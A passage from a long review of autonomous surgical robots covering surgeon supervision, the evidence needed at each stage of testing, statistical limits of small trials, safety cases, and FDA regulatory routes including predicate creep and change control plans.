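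A robot can also show how uncertain it is. The review describes a system for simulated brain tumour surgery that shows where the match between scan and patient is reliable and where it isn't. This is more useful than a single score because the surgeon can take extra care in the doubtful areas. But a network can be wrong and still show little uncertainty, and a reassuring display could then make automation bias worse.

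### Planned handovers

At a planned handover point, the robot stops in a safe position and waits for a person. The supervisor can then take as long as the decision needs, rather than having to react within a second. In the part of gallbladder removal that SRT-H performs, the irreversible actions are placing six clips and making two cuts. A 15-second check before each would add only two minutes and give the supervisor eight chances to notice that the robot is about to clip or cut the wrong duct.

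Handovers between surgeon and robot need testing in both directions. One of the four operations on live rabbits failed as the surgeon passed control to the robot. When the surgeon takes control back, the robot has to release it promptly and safely, and the surgeon needs to know what each instrument is holding. Otherwise, a surgeon who takes over to prevent one injury might open a gripper that was closing off a bleeding vessel.

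### Rehearsals and team roles

Surgical teams already rehearse emergencies with teleoperated robots, including some in which they must undock the robot, which means quickly detaching it from the patient. Ryan, Shakir and Francis (2026) report in *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* that no standard procedure for this is widely used. In *Perceived learning curve of the nursing team using the da vinci XI*, seven of 25 staff at a Brazilian hospital had encountered an emergency undocking, mostly because of power failures or an unstable system.

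Practice makes teams faster in emergencies. In *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, teams rehearsed a cardiac arrest three times, and the average time before they started chest compressions fell from 58 to 32 seconds. Undocking took 21 seconds with the da Vinci and 41 with another robot, so the robot's design matters too. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that 20 rehearsals of an emergency switch to open surgery cut the time it took by 55 percent. The team improved its leadership, defined roles more clearly and rearranged the operating room after the first rehearsal.

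Written instructions can also help. In *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 31 surgeons and trainees to handle simulated faults with or without a checklist. Those with the checklist resolved the third fault 43 percent faster.

Robotic surgery teams need clear roles because no one member sees everything. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* describes how surgeons become immersed in the console and lose track of the room, while bedside staff with less to do may disengage. An autonomous robot could add to both problems. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) also warns that decisions made by AI could leave staff unsure who is in charge. The team should agree beforehand who watches the instruments, who watches the patient's vital signs, and who removes the robot in an emergency, and anyone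 should be able to call for a stop.

These rehearsals show that teams can learn to respond quickly once they know there is an emergency. They don't test whether anyone would notice an autonomous robot preparing to cut the wrong duct with no sign of a malfunction. A better rehearsal would introduce that error without warning, in a long simulated operation that had gone well until then.

### Must a surgeon always be present?

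In *The Bot is Up!* (2026), paediatric surgeon Jones and bioethicist Bramstedt argue that keeping a surgeon in the loop is an ethical requirement for now. They base this on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act in advance to prevent harm. They want the surgeon present and engaged, able to override the robot at any time and accountable for the operation. They also want the robot to alert the surgeon when it is uncertain what to do.

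One of their fictional cases shows what a surgeon might add. A robot completes the planned operation but misses a treatable tumour next to the site while the surgeon is not supervising. Six months later, the patient returns with symptoms and a much larger tumour. A program that checked only the robot's movements would have found nothing wrong, whereas a surgeon might have noticed the tumour. Being in the room isn't enough, though, because a complacent surgeon might have missed it too.

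Patients appear to want a surgeon in charge. For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery at one American medical centre. Nearly all wanted the surgeon to keep a high level of control over every part of the process, from planning to handling the instruments. Fifty-six percent were quite or extremely willing to have semi-autonomous surgery, but only 14 percent were that willing if the robot controlled decisions that could cause a disability. Few of the patients contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

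The argument against an absolute rule is that some patients can't reach a specialist in time. Yang, Kang and colleagues give the example of strokes in which a clot blocks a major artery in the brain. Doctors can often remove the clot with a catheter, but many rural hospitals have nobody who can do it, and patients lose time during the transfer to a larger centre. *Evolving surgical teams* cites a worldwide shortage of about 143 million operations a year.

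Yang, Kang and colleagues propose placing catheter robots in local hospitals under a remote specialist's supervision. Local staff would insert the catheter into the blood vessel, which takes modest training. The robot would then plan the hardest part, steering through the vessels to the brain, and carry out the plan once the specialist approved it. It would pause if it detected a fault, and local staff would learn when and how to intervene. Doctors have treated heart arteries by remote control from about 20 miles away, but robotic stroke treatment is at an earlier stage.

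Distance makes some interventions slower. In *Telesurgery of Microscopic Micromanipulator System “NeuRobot” in Neurosurgery*, operators did a simple task with a remotely controlled robot. In their first session, the task took an average of 62 seconds with a 0.1-second delay and 157 seconds with a 0.7-second delay. At the longer delay, a tool moving at 10 millimetres per second travels another 7 millimetres before a stop command takes effect. If a catheter tears an artery, a remote specialist can't reach the patient. Surgeons interviewed for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* said they have to respond to bleeding within seconds.

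For planned surgery in a well-staffed hospital, Jones and Bramstedt have the stronger case, because having a surgeon present is a small burden compared with the injury one might prevent. In an emergency, insisting on a specialist could do more harm than good. Suppose a remotely supervised robot seriously injured three more patients in 100 than a specialist would, but the transfer to that specialist deprived ten in 100 of their chance of a good recovery. These numbers are invented, and nobody has the real ones yet for stroke robots. The hospital would also need someone on site who could keep the patient alive if the robot failed, which rules out many of the places where surgeons are scarcest.

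## How much evidence is needed before patients are treated?

A team can reasonably treat its first few patients under close supervision once tests on phantoms, tissue and live animals have gone well. Showing that a robot rarely causes serious injury takes far more evidence, often a thousand cases or more, and most of it can only come from patients. Teams therefore have to gather the evidence in stages, and they should let the robot act unsupervised only to the extent that the results so far justify.

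### From simulation to routine use

The table gives the usual order of tests.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Which designs fail, over thousands of cheap runs, including faults too dangerous to stage on a patient | Problems caused by anything the simulator models wrongly |
| Phantom | Faults in real motors, cameras and calibration | How living tissue bleeds, tears and varies |
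| Ex vivo tissue or cadaver | How the instruments grip and cut real tissue and, in a cadaver, fit human anatomy | The effects of bleeding, breathing and healing |
| Live animals | Whether the robot copes with bleeding and movement, and how the tissue heals | The effects of human anatomy and disease, and rare failures |
| First patients | Unexpected problems in people and in the operating room | How often serious injuries happen |
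| Controlled trial | Whether patients do better or worse than with standard care | Very rare or late harm, and results in hospitals unlike those in the trial |
| Routine use | Rare injuries and changes in performance over time | How the same patients would have done with another treatment |

Each stage of testing isn't always more realistic than the last. Live pigs have the blood flow that cadavers lack, but not human anatomy, so neither can replace the other. The most realistic laboratory tests tend to be the smallest because they cost the most. SRT-H clipped and cut on eight gallbladders from dead pigs, and the learned appendectomy robot operated on four live rabbits.

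### The IDEAL framework

*Health technology assessment of surgical robots* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains why the established methods for testing drugs are poorly suited to surgery. The result of an operation depends on who performs it and how much practice they have had. Developers keep changing the device as they learn from early cases. Surgeons and patients may also have strong preferences, which makes it hard to assign treatments at random.

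The IDEAL framework, first published in 2009, allows for these problems by dividing the testing of new operations and devices into five stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study.

- Stage 0 covers the work before any patient is treated.
- Stage 1 is the first use in people, with fewer than ten carefully selected patients.
- Stage 2a involves a few more selected patients while the team refines the device into a stable version.
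- In stage 2b, several centres follow larger groups of patients, agree on who should have the treatment and check whether a randomised trial is feasible.
- Stage 3 compares the treatment with standard care, usually in a randomised trial.
- Stage 4 monitors it in routine use.

*The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adapts these stages to robots and asks developers to consider the device, the clinician, the patient and the health system at each one. According to *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* (Guzman, Marwaha and colleagues, 2026), a robot that contains AI should have its AI components tested separately, then go through simulation, before it reaches patients. The early patient studies should follow DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline for the first clinical tests of AI that supports decisions. According to the review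 *Upcoming multi-visceral robotic surgery systems*, the IDEAL recommendations also call for developers to document every change to the device.

Few surgical robots have gone through all the stages of evaluation. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms*, a review from December 2023, found that most had published evaluations only up to stage 2b. The exception was Intuitive, the maker of the da Vinci, which had had more than 20 years to collect data. A surgeon controls most of these robots throughout the operation, so the way they have been evaluated is a poor model for robots that act by themselves.

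Authors also define the stages differently. *No frugal innovation without frugal evaluation* defines stage 1 as first-in-human studies, whereas *A registry-based modified IDEAL stage 2b evaluation of urological procedures* describes it as mostly laboratory and cadaver work. Nasiri, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Image-based Robotic Assistance and Guidance Environment (MIRAGE)*, place their surgical navigation display at stages 0 to 1, with some elements of 2a, after testing it only on phantoms. Their clear statement that this isn't evidence of better patient outcomes is more informative than the stage number.

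### Agreeing on tests for stroke robots

IDEAL sets the order of studies but does not specify which phantom to use or what to measure on it. A group named START has tried to settle those details for robots that perform mechanical thrombectomy, the removal of clots from brain arteries. *A Position Statement on Endovascular Models and Effectiveness Metrics for Mechanical Thrombectomy* (Robertshaw, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) sets out the group's conclusions. Until then the field had no standard test models or measures, so researchers could not properly compare results from different teams.

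The group met in London in April 2024 and then ran a three-round Delphi survey. All 22 panellists completed every round. A proposal passed if at least 80 percent agreed, not counting anyone who answered "unsure". Fourteen panellists were academic researchers, seven were clinicians, five were data scientists or engineers, three came from industry, two represented patients and one was a statistician. Some fit more than one category. Eighteen worked in Europe and four in North America. Two professional societies, one American and one British, endorsed the statement.

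The panel wanted every kind of test, from simulation to live animals, to use a catheter and guidewire together in realistic vessels that deform and contain diseased sections. Building all this from the start would be too expensive for many teams, so the statement describes three levels of test model. A simple model has realistic vessel shapes, a standard one adds vessels that deform, and a complex one adds blood flow, a pulse and disease.

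For tests before live animals, the chosen measures include:

- the success rate, the only measure with unanimous support in every setting;
- the number of phases completed;
- failures, such as entering the wrong branch of an artery;
- handling errors;
- the time taken;
- the forces at the instrument's tip, at its base and on the vessel wall.

Studies in live animals and patients measure clinical outcomes: how well blood flow returns, and whether the procedure pierces or tears a vessel, causes bleeding in the skull, or sends pieces of clot farther into the brain.

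Nobody knows how much force is dangerous, which is a weak point in the evidence. Robertshaw and colleagues suggest comparing the robot's forces with an expert's, but no established method exists for doing so. They call for research linking forces measured on the bench to injuries in patients. They leave force out of their shortlist of measures for early studies, which is understandable because force sensors can interfere with the instruments. Leaving it out, however, means that an early comparison could favour a robot that reaches the clot quickly over one that uses less force.

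The panel was also small and drawn mainly from people who had attended a meeting on AI and robotic thrombectomy. By the last round, 19 of the 22 panelists supported fully autonomous thrombectomy, though the statement describes the technology as being at the experimental proof-of-concept stage. Several votes on clinical measures included only 11 or 12 people because the rest were unsure.

### Can simulated trials replace physical ones?

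Simulated trials are cheap, repeatable and harmless, so replacing physical trials with them would greatly speed up development. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* provides one of the most direct tests of this idea in surgery. Its simulator is a world model, a network trained on recordings to predict how a scene will change when the robot moves. The policy receives a real starting image and outputs the robot's next movements. The world model generates the next 12 video frames, the policy responds to the last one, and the loop continues. Another network then classifies the finished video as a success or failure.

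The team compared six policies on four suturing tasks, running each policy ten times per task on a real robot. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72 when people judged the simulated videos and 0.76 when the network did, so the simulated scores accounted for slightly more than half of the variation in the real ones. With human judges, the correlation ranged from 0.84 for tying a knot to 0.47 for passing the needle from one gripper to the other. However, six policies are too few to estimate the correlation for any one task precisely.

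Simulated success rates were also about 14 percentage points too high on average. In some simulated runs, the needle jumped into a gripper that should have missed it. When the team trained the world model without recordings of failed attempts, the overestimate grew to 32.5 points. The pig gallbladder results call for caution for the same reason. The policy succeeded in eight of nine simulated trials and seven of nine real ones, but that simulator was trained on recordings of successes and recoveries from errors, with no failed attempts.

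More simulated trials would not correct such errors. If the world model's training data included no arterial bleeding, a million simulated operations without bleeding would be no evidence of how often the real robot would cause it. The policy and the simulator may also make the same mistakes. *Surgical WAM* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used a world model to control a simulated robot directly, and pretraining the model on surgical video raised its average success rate on four tasks from 63.5 to 77.8 percent. The model was built on the same Cosmos family as the simulator above, but it was tested in a separate, conventional simulator. This was a good choice, because a simulator built on Cosmos could share the policy's mistakes about how tissue behaves, and the test could then miss them.

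Simulation may predict a robot's positional accuracy better than its success at a task. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found that average position errors in simulation and on a real robot differed by at most 0.61 millimetres where researchers had measured both. For now, simulators are useful for discarding bad designs and rehearsing dangerous faults, but they can't establish how often a robot will injure people.

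### What eight successes prove

SRT-H's eight successes in eight trials look like a perfect record. To see how much they prove, let p be the robot's true success rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is p^8. The lowest success rate compatible with this result, at one-sided 95 percent confidence, is the one that would produce it only 5 percent of the time:

p^8 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/8) ≈ 0.69

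A robot that fails in 31 percent of operations would still complete eight in a row about one time in 20. The rabbit experiment succeeded in three of four operations, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 25 percent.

The same method gives a limit on the rate of a rare injury. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no injuries in n independent cases is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives:

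n × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When r is small, ln(1 − r) is almost equal to −r, so:

r ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends for samples of more than 30. With only eight cases, it gives a limit of 37.5 percent, while the exact formula gives 31 percent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* recommends the exact formula partly because it also works for other confidence levels. At 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes about 4.6.

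| Cases without an injury | Highest injury rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing that a serious injury happens in fewer than 0.3 percent of operations takes about 1,000 operations without a serious injury. The number needed rises to about 1,600 if one injury occurs and to about 2,100 if two occur.

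A safe robot could easily fail this test. If its true injury rate were 0.23 percent, it would have only a 10 percent chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. To have an 80 percent chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 4,500. A team that expects some injuries should therefore plan for a comparison group instead of relying on there being none. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, used this approach. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the researchers could have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000, but they expected a few cases and so added a comparison group.

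A count of zero also means little if nobody looked carefully or for long enough. A cut bile duct may leak within days, but a damaged one can narrow much later. A team that stopped counting when patients went home would miss the narrowing.

### How often do surgeons cause this injury?

The injury rate a robot has to match depends on the patients and on how researchers define the injury. *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Mullens, Sheskey and colleagues, 2025) analysed 737,908 gallbladder removals in patients aged 66 to 99 on Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. The researchers counted bile duct injuries that needed surgical repair within a year. The table shows the rates in the 40 percent of patients they set aside for the main comparison. Both columns cover operations in which a surgeon controlled the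 instruments.

| Patients' overall risk of complications | Ordinary keyhole surgery | Surgeon-controlled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.15% | 0.47% |
| Medium | 0.21% | 0.66% |
| High | 0.33% | 1.03% |
| All patients | 0.23% | 0.72% |

A limit of 0.3 percent would therefore allow an autonomous robot to be somewhat worse than ordinary keyhole surgery overall and twice as dangerous for low-risk patients. Showing that its injury rate is below 0.15 percent would take about 2,000 cases without an injury.

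The high rate with surgeon-controlled robots is disputed. In *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, Mukadam, Dang and colleagues (2026) cite major injury rates of 0 to 0.1 percent among experienced surgeons, and an analysis of more than a million non-elective operations that found no significant difference between the two methods. Mullens and colleagues suggest that part of the gap may come from surgeons still learning to use the robot. Both sets of results could be right, because national figures include beginners, who are mostly absent from expert centres' reports.

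The definition of injury also matters. *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy* gives rates for major injuries of 0.1 percent in planned keyhole operations and 0.3 percent in emergencies. Including minor injuries raises these to 0.4 and 0.8 percent. A developer could make a robot look better than surgeons by counting only its major injuries in planned operations and comparing the result with a human rate that includes minor injuries or emergencies. A comparison with old records would also set too low a standard. *Validation of the new “Brandenburg Acute Bile Duct (BABD) injury classification” system* cites a fall in the injury rate from 0.69 percent in the late 1990s to 0.22 percent in 2010–2014.

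### When 1,000 cases count as fewer

The rule of three assumes that every case is an independent test of the same robot. Cases from one hospital share surgeons, endoscopes, a patient population and a way of preparing for surgery, so they may all go well for the same reason.

Suppose a robot never injures anyone at nine of ten hospitals, but at the tenth an unfamiliar endoscope causes it to injure 3 percent of patients. The average rate is 0.3 percent. A team that did all 1,000 cases at one hospital chosen at random would have a 90 percent chance of picking a safe one and seeing no injuries. If the team instead did 100 cases at each hospital, it would have about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one injury (1 − 0.97^100).

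Statisticians often make a rough correction by dividing the number of cases by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of cases per hospital, and ρ measures how much more alike two cases from the same hospital are than two from different hospitals. In this example, ρ is about 0.027. With 100 cases per hospital, the design effect is about 3.7, so 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 270 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 0.3 to 1.1 percent. If all 1,000 cases come from one hospital, they are equivalent to only about 36 independent ones. Adding more cases from that hospital barely helps, because the equivalent number can't exceed 1/ρ, or about 37. A team with data from only one hospital also can't estimate ρ.

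Software updates cause a similar problem. Suppose a company reports 1,000 operations without a serious injury, but 400 used the first version of the policy, 350 the second and only 250 the one now on sale. For the current version alone, the upper limit is 1.2 percent. Pooling all 1,000 means assuming that retraining did not make the robot more dangerous. That assumption is risky because the appendectomy robot committed far more safety violations in simulation when its team retrained more of the vision network.

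Not every update requires a team to collect all its evidence again. A clearer screen layout, for example, is unlikely to change where the robot cuts. Zhang and colleagues recommend Bayesian methods, which combine earlier results with new ones. A team can use these methods to give old cases partial weight, but it has to justify how much. For a retrained policy, that weight should be small until the new version has passed the earlier tests again.

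### What a trial should fix in advance

A trial's organisers can influence its result through choices that look minor, so they should make those choices before seeing any data. One is which patients to include. If the robot operates only on patients with clear anatomy, the surgeons in the comparison group should get equally clear cases, and the report should state how many patients were excluded as unsuitable for the robot.

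A trial should compare an autonomous robot with the best treatment the patients would otherwise get. On the Medicare figures, comparing it with surgeon-controlled robots would set a standard three times lower than comparing it with ordinary keyhole surgery. The surgeons' skill also matters. Mascagni and colleagues describe COLOR III, a rectal cancer surgery trial that required surgeons to submit unedited videos and reach a minimum score before taking part. A robot trial could use the same method to avoid comparing the machine with beginners.

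Outcomes need weights that reflect how serious they are. Suppose a trial gives 1 point for a delay, 10 for a bile leak that needs another procedure and 100 for a severed bile duct. These invented results are for 1,000 patients in each group:

| Outcome | Points each | Robot | Surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 | 150 | 20 |
| Bile leak | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Severed bile duct | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| Total points | | 310 | 340 |

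The robot does slightly better. If each delay counted for 2 points, the surgeons would do better, with a total of 360 to the robot's 460. Both weights are defensible, so the organisers should choose one before seeing the results. They should also set a separate limit on severed ducts, so that a robot can't make up for them by saving time.

The trial should count every time a person helps the robot, including when someone repositions an instrument or restarts a step. The analysis should keep patients in the robot group even if their surgeon took over. Otherwise the results will omit the robot's worst cases, as the accuracy results for dental implants omitted one.

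Surgeons' interventions can also reveal danger before anyone is hurt. Suppose no patient is injured in 500 operations, but in five of them surgeons have to stop the robot from clipping the wrong duct. If surgeons catch 90 percent of these mistakes, the robot would still clip the wrong duct in about one patient in 900, a risk that the injury count alone would not show.

Stopping rules protect patients if the robot turns out to be dangerous. For example, the organisers could agree to end the trial if two serious injuries occur among the first 100 patients in the robot group. This rule would end the trial by mistake about 4 percent of the time if the true rate of serious injury is 0.3 percent, and would end it about 80 percent of the time if the true rate is 3 percent. The organisers should still pause the trial after a single serious injury while independent experts investigate.

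The software should stay frozen during the comparative trial. The team can make changes in stage 2a, before the trial, and resume updates afterwards with monitoring in place, so the freeze need not conflict with the view in IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) that robots containing AI need continuous evaluation. If the team has to fix a dangerous fault during the trial, it should report the results from before and after the change separately.

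Even a well-designed trial may be too small to measure the worst injuries. *National implementation of an optimal standardised technique for right-sided colon cancer* describes a study of a standardised operation with an expected complication rate of 26 percent. The researchers decided beforehand to accept a rate of up to 33 percent and calculated that they needed 1,095 patients. Bile duct injury is about 100 times rarer, at 0.23 percent. If the robot and the surgeons were equally safe, a trial would need roughly 5,400 patients in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out a doubling of that rate.

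Guzman and colleagues want the riskiest devices to go through randomised trials large enough to measure safety, but their table of requirements gives the minimum number of procedures only as a placeholder, "X". A more realistic plan is to measure common complications in a randomised trial, then extend use gradually while a registry records every serious injury. Until the registry is large enough, the surgeon should continue to confirm each irreversible step.

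### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a specific claim, breaks it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. For the gallbladder robot, the main claim might be that it will clip or cut the common bile duct in no more than 0.04 percent of planned operations. The evidence below is invented.

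| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot approaches the wrong duct in no more than 0.4% of operations | No wrong approach in 750 operations, in which the robot paused before every clip so that a surgeon could check |
| A separate anatomy check catches at least 90% of wrong approaches | All 29 wrong approaches caught in a set of test recordings |
| The robot stops safely when the check fails it | Faults introduced on purpose in phantoms and live animals |
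| The tests apply to the patients the hospital will treat | Same software version, several hospitals and the same entry criteria |

If the first two claims are true, the robot clips the wrong duct in at most 0.4% × 10% = 0.04% of operations. Showing this directly would take about 7,500 operations without an injury, ten times the 750 in the first row. The surgeon's check also protects those 750 patients while the team collects the evidence. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so the team can claim only 90% confidence that both hold.

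The weakest part of this argument is the choice of the 29 recordings. If they show surgeons' mistakes, or mistakes staged by the team, the check might catch them all and still miss the robot's own mistakes. Severe inflammation, for example, could mislead both the policy and the check. The right test would use wrong approaches the robot made by itself. But if it makes one in every 250 operations, collecting 29 would take about 7,250 operations, almost as many as it would take to show the low injury rate directly.

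The team could find such mistakes sooner by running the policy on recordings of difficult anatomy and checking which duct it would have approached. This poses no risk to patients, but the robot might have seen the anatomy differently if it had been moving the tissue itself.

A safety case should also specify which results would overturn it. The first claim allows for an average of one approach to the wrong duct in 250 operations. If the robot made four in its next 250, that claim would no longer be credible, and the hospital should go back to having a surgeon confirm every clip.

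## What do regulators and liability law require?

The United States and the European Union both regulate autonomous medical robots as medical devices, with no separate approval route. A white paper from SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal surgeons, argues that device classes are a poor fit for surgical instruments with built-in AI because they were designed for products with fixed functions. A robot's class still largely determines how much evidence its manufacturer needs before selling it.

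### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three main routes to market.

| Route | Typical device | What the manufacturer has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate risk, similar to a device already on sale | Substantial equivalence to that older device, called the predicate |
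| De Novo classification | Low or moderate risk, with no suitable predicate | Reasonable safety and effectiveness under controls the FDA sets for the new type |
| Premarket approval | High risk | Reasonable safety and effectiveness, supported by clinical evidence |

Most AI-enabled devices and most surgical robots have reached the market through the 510(k) route. The new device must have the same intended use as the earlier device it is compared with, called the predicate. Its technology may differ, but the differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness, and test data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by comparison with an older device.

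A De Novo decision creates a new category, and later devices of the same type can use the first as a predicate. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, cites Apple's electrocardiogram feature, which went through De Novo and opened the way for similar consumer products.

De Novo or premarket approval seems the right route for a gallbladder robot that places its own clips. The robot could injure a patient by mistaking one duct for another, an error that a surgeon-controlled robot can't make by itself. A manufacturer could argue that both robots have the same intended use, keyhole surgery, but the route would still depend on whether this new way of injuring the patient counts as a different question of safety.

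### How small changes can add up to autonomy

Predicate creep is the build-up of differences over a chain of 510(k) clearances, in which the FDA compares each device with an earlier one. The Maestro, a robot made by Moon Surgical that holds instruments during keyhole surgery, shows how such a chain can add autonomy:

1. In December 2022, the FDA (2022) cleared the Maestro to hold and position instruments. The surgeon moves an instrument by hand, and the arm keeps it where the surgeon leaves it.
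2. In June 2024, the FDA (2024) cleared a version as a Class I device, under the rule for operating tables and their accessories.
3. A later clearance added ScoPilot, which makes the camera follow the tip of a chosen instrument. The surgeon decides when to use it, according to Innolitics. A presentation by the FDA uses it as an example of machine learning that moves a camera autonomously.
4. Another clearance added wireless connections for sending out data logs and, Innolitics reports, a plan for future changes to ScoPilot.

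The Maestro went from holding a camera still to choosing where to point it. The stakes are low with a camera, and the FDA reviewed the change, but a similar series of additions could produce a more dangerous robot. A manufacturer might add a function that holds tissue aside, then one that clips a duct the surgeon has marked, and finally one that chooses the duct. Each addition would look modest compared with the previous version, but the last would let the robot choose which duct to clip, and mistakes in that choice cause most bile duct injuries.

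*The Use of Predicates in FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*, a thesis that traced the ancestry of several surgical robots, found significant evidence of predicate creep. It recommends new guidelines for classifying risk and deciding how much evidence a 510(k) device needs. Innolitics analyzed how far predicates can stretch and found that small moves between categories of intended use are routine, while it associates large jumps into autonomy with De Novo. This should stop a manufacturer from going straight from a camera holder to autonomous clipping, but it offers less protection if the manufacturer reaches autonomous clipping in small steps. The FDA could reduce the problem by also comparing each new robot with the first device in its chain of predicates.

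### Changing the software after approval

The FDA normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects a new submission for any change that could significantly affect safety, but manufacturers of robots that use machine learning will want to retrain them often. In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued its final guidance on these plans for AI, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

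As Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, explain, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for each change, covering the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release, and when to go back to the old version;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

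A manufacturer that follows the plan exactly can release the update without another submission. The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. For example, a plan can include retraining a patient monitor to give fewer false alarms, but not adding a new kind of prediction. Similarly, a plan for ScoPilot could cover better instrument tracking, but not a new ability to hold tissue.

The guidance also limits one form of predicate creep. If another manufacturer uses the device as a predicate, the FDA compares the new product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can become a predicate only after the FDA has cleared that version.

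An update plan protects patients only if its pass marks measure what matters for safety. Suppose the makers of the learned appendectomy robot had planned to retrain its vision network and to judge updates by their error on recorded surgery. In their simulator, retraining more of the network lowered this error but made safety violations far more common, so a dangerous update would have passed. Under the guidance, manufacturers should check that an update hasn't made anything else worse. That check would have caught the problem if the plan had covered safety violations.

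Plans can also allow different updates at different hospitals. This could help software that identifies the phase of an operation, which tends to work better after training on a hospital's own videos. But each hospital would then use a slightly different robot, so good results at one hospital would be weaker evidence of how well the robots work at others.

China's 2022 review guideline for AI medical devices assesses updates after they are made. It generally treats a change of algorithm as a major update that needs regulatory review. Retraining the same algorithm on new data also counts as major if performance differs significantly from that of the registered version. Comparing performance this way works reasonably well for a diagnostic program with a single accuracy score, but less well for a robot, whose average success rate can stay the same while its failures become more dangerous.

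### Guidance the FDA has not issued

The FDA still has no guidance on what manufacturers need to show for autonomous functions in surgical robots. Its device centre's plan, *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*, includes "Robotically-Assisted Surgical Devices", but only on the "Under Construction" list, which covers documents the FDA intends to develop as resources permit. The FDA planned to publish the documents on the other two lists during the year. The fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026, and no draft seems to have appeared.

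### The FDA's ideas for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The agency's page about it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't change policy. It also leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. Comments closed on 19 October. The law firm Covington's alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), warns that formal guidance could be years away. The FDA published a similar paper on AI in 2019, and the main guidance documents followed several years later.

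*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) places each software function on a grid according to how independently it acts and how serious the consequences would be if its output were wrong. The four levels of independence are giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. The consequences range from limited to severe.

The FDA's grid improves on a single scale of autonomy because it separates how independently a device acts from how much harm it could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports two fully autonomous examples from the FDA's paper, in which prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep infection ranks lower than starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke. Among robots, Aletta drawing blood would rank well below a machine that cut bile ducts with the same degree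 of supervision. But as Covington points out, the FDA has not said how the grid relates to Classes I to III, or how much evidence each part of it would require.

The FDA is considering an assessment of competence before sale, loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. Developers can't test an open-ended AI system on every possible input, just as medical schools can't examine a doctor on every possible case. The assessment would start with benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings. The FDA would evaluate the finished device, not just the general-purpose model inside it.

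### Would this cover a robot driven by a vision-language-action model?

Whether a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model counts as generative AI depends on how broadly the FDA reads its own definition. The definition, as quoted in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026), covers models that imitate their input data to "generate derived synthetic content", such as images, video, audio, text and "other digital content". Motor commands are digital, and a diffusion policy generates them by imitating recorded movements. But the specific examples are all things people read, watch or hear. Both readings are defensible, so the FDA should say whether movements count.

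The same uncertainty affects claims about what the agency has already authorised. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI but none enabled by generative AI. Yet Innolitics cites UpDoc, a system cleared in December 2025, as a narrow, supervised use of a large language model. In its account, the model handles the conversation, with a fixed protocol behind it. Similarly, a surgical robot could use a generative model to interpret the surgeon's instructions and a conventional controller to move the arm. That would make the robot easier to test, but it would lose the main attraction of a vision-language-action model, which is that one network does both.

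Even if these robots are covered, the proposed tests only partly suit them. Innolitics lists five ways to confirm performance in clinical settings. One runs the system on data from past patients, which for a robot means scoring its policy on recorded surgery, with the weaknesses described earlier. Another uses trained actors as patients, which can work for a chatbot but not for a robot that cuts tissue.

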